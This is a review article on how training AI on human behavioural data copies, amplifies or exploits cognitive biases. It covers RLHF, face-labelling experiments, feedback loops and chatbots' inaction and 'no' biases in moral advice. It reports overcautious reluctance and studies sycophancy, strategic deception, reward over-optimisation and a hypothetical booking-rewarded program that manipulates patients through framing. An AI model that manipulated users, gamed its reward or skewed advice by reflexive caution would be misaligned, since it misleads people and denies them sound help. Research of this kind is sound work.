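# Training AI on human behavioural data: how it can amplify cognitive biases and manipulative strategies

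## What AI systems learn from people, and how a bias can grow

Human behavioural data are records of what people write, choose, click on, label or approve of, and developers use them to train most of the AI systems that the public encounters. A chatbot learns first from text that people wrote for other readers, and later from people's opinions of its answers. A social media feed learns from what its users click. People make systematic errors of judgment, so the records contain those errors as well as the knowledge and skill that developers want. A system may reproduce an error at the same strength as in the data. Sometimes it shows the error more strongly than people did, which is called bias amplification, and sometimes it learns to exploit the error in people who make it. The outcome depends largely on the kind of record used and what developers train the system to do with it.

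### Four kinds of record

Text is the largest source of human behavioural data for AI training. The training sets behind leading language models contain an immense number of examples from across the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A model is trained to predict how each passage continues, and to do this well it has to learn the patterns in the writing. These include grammar and facts, but also how people misjudge risks, haggle, flatter and make excuses.

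Recorded choices are narrower and easier to score. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Maia-3 on fast games played by people on the chess site Lichess. Given a position and both players' ratings, Maia-3 predicts the move the person made, and it is right 57.1% of the time. Because the goal is to match human moves, including mistakes, Maia-3 is marked wrong if it predicts the best move when a weak player blundered. The team also used the network design in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns to win by playing against itself. The new design added over 100 points to its Elo rating, while a major release rarely adds more than 50. The same design therefore produced both a mimic of human play and a far stronger player, but only the mimic was trained to reproduce human errors.

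People can also change their choices when they know that an AI will learn from them, as they did in an experiment by Treiman, Ho and Kool at Washington University in St. Louis, described in the university's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Data collected this way show how people behave when they are teaching an AI, which may not be how they behave the rest of the time.

Clicks are one of several signals that platforms use, along with views, shares, replies and time spent. The social network X published its ranking code in January 2026. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a model estimates the probability that a user will take each of 15 actions on a post, including liking, replying, lingering, blocking and reporting, and the system ranks posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. The model only predicts these actions, but the ranking shows people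 the posts most likely to prompt the favoured ones, so the platform ends up trying to get more of the signal it records.

The content a platform gets more of depends on the signal it optimises for. YouTube's early recommendations relied heavily on click-through rate, the share of people offered a video who click on it, and around 2011–2012 the company moved to watch time and session length. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives two explanations for the change: clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails and titles, and watch time converts more directly into advertising. Both may be true, but watch time still doesn't measure what viewers would say they value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues more broadly that high-volume behavioural signals over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so systems learn more about people's reflexes than their considered wishes.

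The fourth kind of record is a rating, such as a label on a photograph, a thumbs-up, or a judgement that one answer is better than another. People give ratings on purpose, but a rating also captures whatever happened to please or sway the rater. Developers train image classifiers to give the label that a person would give, whereas they train chatbots to produce answers that people will rate highly.

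A system can be trained on records of human behaviour to predict that behaviour, to imitate it, or to act in ways that elicit more of it. Prediction and imitation are closely related, since a model that can estimate a chess player's next move can also play it. The third task differs more because imitation ties a system to things that people did, whereas training for clicks or approval can produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the data, as long as it brings in more clicks or approval.

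### How developers train a language model

Language models are trained on several of these tasks in turn. In the first stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model some text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to make the token that came next in the text more probable. It repeats this for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

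The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example that starts with an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006. A base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

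That further training is fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of examples or ratings to shape how the model behaves. It usually begins with demonstrations. Developers give the model nothing but questions followed by good answers, and the task is still to predict the next token. Demonstrations are of less help where nobody can write down the ideal answer but people can tell which of two they prefer. For such cases developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. After the demonstrations it goes like this:

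1. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to turn those verdicts into scores. In the usual form, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the verdicts.
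3. The language model writes many answers to a range of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

In the third step, the reward model replaces the human raters. Lambert calls its signal "at best a proxy objective". If the raters slightly preferred long or flattering answers, the reward model will probably score those answers higher too, and the third step searches for answers that score well for whatever reason. Taken too far, this search becomes over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was supposed to measure stalls or falls.

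RLHF is now only one part of what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes a growing share of the computing power. It rewards answers that a program can check, for example in mathematics or code, and human opinion has no direct role in it. Developers also train models on the output of other models, which can presumably pass on human habits indirectly. After release, they collect users' feedback and use it to make changes.

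Biases can enter or fade at more than one of these points. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces models' patterns of cognitive bias mainly to pretraining. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which biases weakened or vanished in later models and another in which instruction tuning added biases that the base model lacked.

### Bias, manipulation and deceptive altruism

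A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgment, whereas "bias" in discussions of AI often means worse treatment of one sex or ethnic group. One example of a cognitive bias is changing one's answer when only the wording changes. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* repeats an illustration from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A doctor can say that the odds of surviving the month after surgery are 90%, or that 10% of patients die within the month. Both statements describe the same odds, but the first is more reassuring.

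McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, measured this framing effect. They asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures were given as the chance of living rather than the chance of dying.

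The standard behind this example is that equivalent descriptions should get the same answer. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, a 2015 critique, denies that this is a general norm of rational behaviour. The objection has some merit, because speakers choose their words for reasons, and a patient might sensibly take talk of survival as a hint that the surgeon thinks well of the operation. A finding of bias, in people or machines, is therefore only as good as the standard it rests on. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* summarises a test of eight biases across a broad set of language models, in which the models behaved in line with the bias in 18 to 57% of instances. Someone who rejects the standard behind one of those biases would interpret that part of the result differently.

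People can also exploit each other's biases. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google researchers, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion changes what someone believes or does by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

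*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that also tested a model on human participants, draws the same contrast from the listener's side. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation bypasses that scrutiny. The paper distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts the options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out. Deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, is only one kind of manipulation, since a person can also play on someone's guilt without lying. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation harms people as a process even when it fails, because it disrespects their ability to deliberate. Whether its outcome also harms them depends on whether it works and whether the change goes against their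 interests.

The two papers differ on intention. Akbulut and colleagues write about deliberately circumventing someone's reason. The 2024 definition of manipulative output covers only how the output is likely to work on people, which makes it easier to apply to a program whose intentions, if it has any, are disputed. Neither definition clearly separates manipulative from non-manipulative influence in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

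"Deceptive altruism", which has no settled definition, is used here to mean behaviour or self-description that looks generous but serves another purpose or does not match the agent's own actions. For example, a shopping assistant might claim to care only about the customer but steer every customer to the most expensive plan. The nearest established idea is moral hypocrisy, which psychologists commonly define as appearing moral instead of being moral. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* distinguishes two forms of it: judging oneself more leniently than others, and saying one thing while doing another. The shopping assistant is an example of the second. Psychologists link such hypocrisy with deception that may be deliberate or unconscious, according to *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy*, a brain-stimulation study.

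Both words in "deceptive altruism" are hard to define. Schefczyk and Peacock (2010) argue in *Altruism as a Thick Concept* that behavioural and psychological definitions of altruism both leave out its normative component. In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) distinguish strategic deception, where a system has reasoned that deceiving will promote a goal, from sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, and from imitating errors in training data. They grant that some people will not count the last two as deception, since the system may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs. The behavioural sense of deceptive altruism leaves that open, because it requires only that the system's conduct not match its generous appearance.

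### Copying, exaggerating and exploiting

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the possible outcomes of training. Suppose patients are choosing between surgery and radiation, and 60% choose surgery when a leaflet gives survival rates, but 40% do when it gives death rates for the same operation. The difference of 20 percentage points is the framing effect.

A developer trains a program on these choices to stand in for patients in a simulation, and the program picks surgery 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under the other. The gap is still 20 points, so the program has copied the bias without amplifying it. A copied bias can still do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists undesirable dispositions learned from human data among the risks that arise when AI agents interact. Its examples are the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's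 loss, self-serving judgments about what is fair, and vengefulness. The paper adds that some human patterns of thought could make conflict less likely.

A second developer uses the same data and predictions but has the program always give the likelier answer. The program now picks surgery every time under the survival wording and never under the death wording, so the gap grows from 20 points to 100. Each answer is still the best available guess at what a patient would choose, but together the answers exaggerate patients' bias because the program turns a modest majority into a certainty. Over-optimisation against a reward model can have the same kind of result, exaggerating a slight preference among raters.

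The third program writes the leaflets. A clinic rewards it for every operation that patients book, and after trying both wordings, it uses survival rates for everyone, including patients whom radiation would suit better. The program itself might give the same answer under either wording if asked which treatment is better, but it has learned to exploit its readers' bias. The leaflet need not deceive anyone, since every figure in it is true. It is still manipulation by the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, because it works through a bias and leads patients to make worse decisions.

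Only the third program is rewarded according to how people react to it. Real systems can combine these routes. A language model may learn a salesman's tricks by imitating text, without being rewarded for using them. Later training that rewards sales or approval could then strengthen the tricks that work.

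## A classifier that exaggerated its human labellers

When a modest majority of people give one answer, a program that always picks the likelier answer can end up giving it every time, as in the surgery example. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a milder version of this in a trained neural network, and tests whether the network's bias would pass to people who worked with it. The experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, had 1,401 participants in total.

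### A slight lean towards "sad"

In the first stage, 50 people each judged 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array stayed on screen for half a second, and the participant then said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The faces came from an existing set of 50 blends ranging from fully sad to fully happy, so every array had a correct answer. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad. Participants answered "more sad" 53.08% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points. Much of this bias came from the first block of trials, where they answered "more sad" 56.72% of the time, compared with 51.87% over the later blocks.

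The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on all 5,000 answers. They tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad, and it answered "more sad" for 65.33% of them. The bias had grown from 3 percentage points to about 15. When they trained the same network on the correct answers instead, it classified 96% of new arrays correctly and showed almost no bias, so something about the human labels caused the exaggeration.

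### Why the network went further than the people

Suppose that 53% of the labels in a training set are "sad", the rest are "happy", and the images carry no usable information. A classifier that always answers "sad" disagrees with the labels 47% of the time. One that answers "sad" for a random 53% of the images disagrees 49.8% of the time (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.47 × 0.53). Minimising errors therefore favours always answering "sad", which improves accuracy by less than 3 points but increases the bias from 3 points to 50.

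Real images do carry information, and how far a classifier drifts towards this extreme depends on how noisy the labels are. The participants' answers matched the truth only 63% of the time. Combined with the 53% figure, this implies that they called about 66% of the truly sad arrays sad, but also about 40% of the truly happy ones. The 40% is an average, and the share must have been closer to half for happy arrays near the midpoint. A slight lean towards "sad" is enough to raise the share above half for some of these arrays, and a classifier that picks the likelier answer will then call them sad every time. If the labels are clean, few arrays have a share close enough to half for a slight lean to matter.

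Glickman and Sharot checked this by retraining the network on labels with different amounts of noise:

| Training labels | Labels that match the truth | Bias in the labels | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers with a slight lean to "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

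The last row is the toy case, where the network called every array sad. The same 3-point bias produced anything from no amplification to the maximum possible, depending on the noise. The network only had to match labels, unlike chatbots trained on users' approval, which are rewarded for pleasing people.

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), however, predicts less amplification when the labels for one group are much noisier than those for the other. The paper measures bias as a gap between groups, and reports an experiment with coloured digits that supports this prediction.

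Choosing the most likely answer doesn't guarantee amplification either. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when a model labels new images and developers then train its successor on them. One test used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the labels were female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, this rose to 97%. In activities with mostly male labels, the male share also grew.

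But when they ran the same procedure on an image classifier whose training pictures were half dogs, the share of "dog" answers rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, even though that classifier also gave its top answer each time. The explanation they favour is that a network trained until it fits every example, including the oddly labelled ones, tends to spread its answers over uncertain images in roughly the proportions of the labels, as if it were sampling. They also showed that if each training run adds at most δ to the bias in its data, and each round brings m new labels from people and k from the model, the total amplification stays below δ(m + k)/m. This limit is 2δ when people supply half the new labels and 5δ when they supply a fifth. A steady supply of human labels keeps the bias bounded, but a model with a large δ can still reach nearly 100%, as the one trained on photographs of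 activities did.

The choice between sampling and picking the top answer also matters for text. Taori and Hashimoto had versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, complete sentences and learn from the results. When the models sampled their words, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a rough sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When they searched for the most probable completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Toxic language fell from 23% of the original data to 11.5% in the models that searched for the most probable text. This fits the toy case, where the minority answer disappears.

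### From the network back to people

In the third stage of the face experiment, 50 new participants first judged arrays on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more arrays. For each, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. They did so in 32.72% of the cases where the network disagreed.

Participants who changed an answer after seeing the network's may simply have been deferring to it. Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the first answers, which participants gave before seeing the network's answer for that array. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.72% in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.44% in the sixth. Participants had picked up the network's bias and were applying it before they saw its answers.

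To test whether people would have the same effect as the network, the researchers replaced it with 50 human participants, who studied 100 answers from the original group and then judged new arrays. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original group's rate. Another 50 participants were then shown this second group's answers. They answered "more sad" 51.45% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, and the rate did not grow over time. When they disagreed with an answer they were shown, they changed their minds only 11.27% of the time.

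This comparison mixes two differences, since the network was more biased than the human partners and participants also knew it was an AI. Two more groups of 50 helped to separate the effects of the answers and the label. One group saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and its "more sad" rate rose from 50.5% to 55.28%. The other saw human answers with an AI label, and its rate rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both the answers and the label contributed. The second result is perhaps more surprising, because the human answers leaned towards "sad" by only about 5 points and had no lasting effect when participants knew that people had given them.

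An accurate AI instead improved people's judgements, although the evidence comes from a different task. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots in a moving cloud were going from left to right. Participants worked with three simple programs, none of them trained on data. One was always correct, one overstated the figure by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors of about the same size. As before, people gave their own estimate first. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.03 points to 13.48. With the biased one, their tendency to overestimate rose from 0.62 points to 2.66, a small fraction of the program's own bias. Both effects were larger in follow-up studies with 50 people each and longer exposure. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures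 both had influenced them equally.

### Stories retold by ChatGPT

A year before the face study appeared, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, looked for human biases in text written by a language model. They borrowed a method like the telephone game, in which each person retells a story to the next and researchers track what survives. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT to summarise stories from five earlier human studies, then fed each summary back to it. They ran five chains of three steps for each study.

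When retelling stories, ChatGPT kept the kinds of detail that people keep. It retained more details that fitted gender stereotypes, such as a wife cooking for her husband's boss, than details that didn't, such as her going out for drinks. It kept bad events more often than good ones, and a student's affair with a professor more often than the student oversleeping. It also kept warnings that a shoe could sprain an ankle more often than remarks about the shoe's smell. Its retellings mostly made ambiguous details negative, such as a man "taking" an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft.

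These results show copying more clearly than amplification. Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that ChatGPT's preferences were similar in direction to people's, with some differences. Unlike people, ChatGPT favoured gossip over other social information. It also favoured details that fit stereotypes from the first step, whereas the early steps of the human chains had favoured details that broke them. Not all of these preferences are cognitive biases in the sense of errors, since remembering a threat is often sensible. The researchers use "bias" for any tendency to pass on one kind of content over another.

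The study is now a historical result about one early chatbot and one prompt, as the researchers anticipated. Most of the change also happened in the first summary, so the chains added little. Later researchers studied longer chains. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) raised the concern that biases too small to notice in one output could grow as models rework each other's text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate text repeatedly. They found that distortion built up, that the amount depended on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and that careful prompting reduced it. However, they measured the loss of information, which need not favour the content that people favour.

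### Beyond half-second glances

The face task was unusually likely to produce amplification. Participants had half a second to look, their answers were close to guesses, and their bias was so slight that it mostly disappeared with practice. The network couldn't lose the bias in the same way, because its training data combined their early mistakes with their later, better answers. By the same argument, a classifier should exaggerate little when its labellers take their time and agree with each other for good reasons.

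The effect of AI on people seems to extend to image generators. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Before and after viewing these pictures, 50 people chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.36% to 38.20%. A control group of 50 who looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. The second round of choices came straight after the pictures, so the experiment didn't measure how long the shift lasts.

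Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, found something similar for first impressions. Participants chose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had written to fit or defy gender stereotypes. Stereotyped advice made people's choices more stereotyped, and advice that defied stereotypes reversed their bias, though less efficiently. In the larger of the first two experiments, with 191 people, participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in the stereotyped advice but only 29% of the bias in the opposite kind. The advice was on screen while people chose, so some of the effect may be compliance rather than learning.

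Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, did remove the AI. In their study, 175 students classified fictitious tissue samples with the help of a program that was wrong about every sample of one kind. Students told nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples while using it and 19% after it was removed. Working alone, they misclassified only 3% of equally difficult samples that the program had got right. So they kept repeating the program's error after its advice stopped, but less often, even within the same session. Warning students that 20% of the recommendations were wrong reduced errors while they used the program. After it was removed, the warned group's error rate was 7%, but the groups no longer differed significantly.

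These studies support the second half of the loop, from AI to people. No one seems to have published a replication of the whole sequence, in which a network is trained on one group's judgements and then influences another's. Collins worries in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that too many studies in this field cost too much to repeat. Cost is a weaker excuse here, since the face task runs online with participants paid £7.50 to £9 an hour, and the data are public.

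Even the original experiment completed the feedback loop only once. Nobody retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so the snowball effect that Glickman and Sharot describe remains an extrapolation. Dohnány and colleagues propose a similar spiral in which chatbots and vulnerable users reinforce each other's beliefs, but theirs is a theoretical framework. A longer experiment would be cheap to run with simulated participants, but its results probably wouldn't be trustworthy. In *Bias Cascade*, Yao (2026) tested language models on 30 simulated social experiments based on classic human studies and found that models could judge an effect correctly and still fail to reproduce it. Results tended to be worse when the causal chain was longer.

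## Moral advice: chatbots that favour inaction more than people do

Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so researchers can't simply count errors, as Glickman and Sharot could in the face experiment, where every array had a correct answer. Instead, they change something about a question that shouldn't matter and see whether the advice changes. One such feature is whether an outcome results from acting or from doing nothing. People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, a replication of the classic finding, suggests part of the reason. Participants saw actions as more intentional than omissions and more strongly linked to the outcome, and these perceptions were associated with harsher judgements.

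*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether chatbots have a stronger bias towards inaction than people do. Three of its four studies compared chatbots with human participants.

### People and chatbots on the same dilemmas

In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) answered 22 dilemmas. Thirteen of the dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as one about medically assisted suicide. The models usually endorsed inaction in these cases, and did so more often than people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they did this whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so strict rule-following doesn't explain the result.

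The other nine dilemmas were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, which set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than the participants in these dilemmas. Their altruism was hypothetical, and a model that recommends sacrifice may not behave generously itself. The researchers suspect that the altruism comes from fine-tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness and may not reflect deep moral reasoning.

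Some of the models' altruism may also be omission bias. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* compares how people and models answered questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that benefits many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Averaged over both versions, the models look about 25 percentage points more altruistic than people, but all of that difference comes from the version where the altruistic choice was to change nothing.

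For the second study, Cheung and colleagues recruited 474 new participants and rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent versions. They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question asked. An earlier preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, identifies GPT-4o as the exception.

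The third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases again. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether the same choice was worded as a "yes" or a "no", 404 Media reports, while the models' "yes–no bias" ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

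### One dilemma in two wordings

404 Media illustrates this with a scenario in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question is "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" and the other is "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" The situation and the options are the same, so anyone with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other.

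| Leave to help? | Stay rather than help? | What the answers recommend |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Staying, both times |
| Yes | No | Helping, both times |
| No | No | Staying, then helping |
| Yes | Yes | Helping, then staying |

Suppose a model has no view on whether the user should stay and help or leave, but answers "no" 65% of the time whichever way the question is worded. It then recommends helping 35% of the time when asked whether to stay and 65% of the time when asked whether to leave. A user can't tell from a single answer that the wording affected the advice.

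These two questions alone cannot reveal omission bias, because a model that consistently recommends staying on the call may just give the call more weight. To test for omission bias, the scenario has to change what happens if the person does nothing. In 404 Media's second version, the call hasn't started and the person is already sitting with their roommate, so doing nothing now means helping the roommate. A model that recommends staying on the call in the first version and staying with the roommate in the second has favoured inaction both times. The two versions don't match perfectly, since walking out of a call may be ruder than missing the start of one.

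The "no" bias is also more clearly an error than omission bias. Recommending both that someone stay and that they leave is hard to defend. A preference for inaction is easier to defend, because many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* adds that people often rely on cognitive biases successfully, and considers judging each bias by its real-world results. By that test, a chatbot's caution might sometimes help, for example when the chatbot knows little about the user's situation, but it would be a disadvantage for someone who needs to report a crime or leave a dangerous home.

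### Evidence that fine-tuning is responsible

The fourth study looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version fine-tuned as a general chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission and "no" biases, but the base model and Centaur did not. Since all three share the same pretraining, the difference must have arisen afterwards.

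Maier told Dolan that the biases came, paradoxically, from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. The ratings developers collect could have this effect. When raters compare two answers, the more cautious one may look more responsible. They don't see what the model would say if the user reversed the question, so they can prefer an answer that contradicts the model's other advice. Over many comparisons, a slight preference for caution could train the model to say "no" more often. This is a conjecture, as Cheung and colleagues compared finished models and did not trace the effect to particular ratings.

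The evidence also comes from one family of models. A base model is poor at answering questions, and erratic answers can average out to no bias. Centaur partly answers this objection because it was trained to make choices in experiments. But it was trained on people's choices, so the result may only show that fine-tuning on different data avoids the problem.

### Evidence that pretraining is responsible

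Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky came to a different conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They measured 32 cognitive biases, 30 of them with tests from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each test compares a neutral control prompt with a treatment prompt, which adds something that tends to bias people. In a test of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, the control asks what percentage of a budget to allocate to some purpose. The treatment first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%.

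The bias score is the average answer to the treatment minus the average answer to the control, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is positive if mentioning 74% raises the allocation, as it would for a typical person, and negative if mentioning it lowers the allocation. A score near zero means no systematic effect.

The researchers used two models whose training data and methods are public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The usual fine-tuned versions of these models differ in some of their biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after fine-tuning, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. They wanted to know whether such differences came from the pretrained models or from the instruction data, the tasks and answers used to fine-tune them.

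To rule out chance, the researchers first repeated each fine-tuning run with three random seeds. The seed sets the order of the examples and some of the starting values. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did, and some biases changed substantially. The average of the three runs gave a pattern of biases that correlated with that of the original fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A bias found in a single fine-tuned model may therefore be a result of the seed.

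In the main experiment, called cross-tuning, researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own instruction data and on the other model's. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consist of conversations, while T5's, Flan, cover more than 1,000 language tasks. Three seeds for each of the four combinations gave 12 models. If instruction data determine the biases, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, but if pretraining does, models with the same pretraining should have similar biases whichever data they were tuned on.

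To compare the models' overall patterns of scores, the researchers listed each model's scores and measured how far apart the lists were. They then grouped the models in different ways and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. This score compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 would mean tight, separate groups, and 0 would mean overlapping groups.

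| How the models are grouped | One score per bias | Separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked best. An automatic method that sorted the models into two groups by their scenario scores, without information about their training, recovered the OLMo and T5 families with two exceptions. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

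Itzhak and colleagues conclude that models "overwhelmingly" keep the biases of their pretraining. This conclusion is stronger than the silhouette scores support, since a score of 0.104 still means a lot of overlap. The experiment also doesn't show that the biases came from human text. OLMo and T5 have different architectures as well as different pretraining data, and either could explain why the families differ.

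### How far the two findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Cheung and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned versions. The cross-tuning experiment compared fine-tuned models with each other, so an effect common to all fine-tuning would not show up as a difference between the groups. Fine-tuning might make biases visible, while pretraining influences which ones appear. The belief bias scores fit this account, since both base models scored close to zero and large scores appeared only after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues similarly propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that later training brings out or adjusts.

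The studies also measured different biases. The set of 32 doesn't include the "no" bias, though it does include status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, which is close to omission bias. The cross-tuning experiment trained models on example answers but not on human ratings, the stage Maier's explanation is about. Its models were also much smaller and older than the chatbots tested on the moral dilemmas.

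If fine-tuning data make only minor adjustments, it is hard to see why the chat version of Llama 3.1 had strong biases and Centaur, built on the same family of models, did not. The Tulu-2 and Flan datasets may be more similar to each other than a chatbot's training is to a collection of psychology experiments. The answer matters for developers because Itzhak and colleagues recommend intervening during pretraining, whereas the Llama comparison suggests changing the training that follows. A more direct test would be to give the moral dilemmas to several pretrained models, each fine-tuned in several ways, with and without human ratings.

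### A bias that people do not have

A more basic objection to calling all of this amplified human bias is that people did not show the "no" bias. Cheung told 404 Media that this made the bias surprising and that its origin was an open question. Dolan reports that participants in the Reddit study, which used everyday dilemmas, showed neither the "no" bias nor omission bias. The claim that models exaggerate a human tendency therefore rests mainly on the weightier dilemmas of the first two studies. It also rests on a comparison with survey participants, who didn't write the models' training text or rate their answers. In the face experiment, researchers could compare a network with the labels it had learned from, but no such comparison exists for these chatbots.

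*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the "no" bias is a moral attitude. Huang used 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, one of them adapted, and collected 1.35 million answers from ten models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, under 23 settings. A "no" can reflect a rejection of the proposal, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards the last option in the prompt. Huang separated these by swapping "approve" for "oppose", reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B.

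Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest bias, scoring −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no". The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of that score and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model showed no detectable preference for rejecting or endorsing proposals. Its apparent moral reluctance is mostly a reaction to the format of the question.

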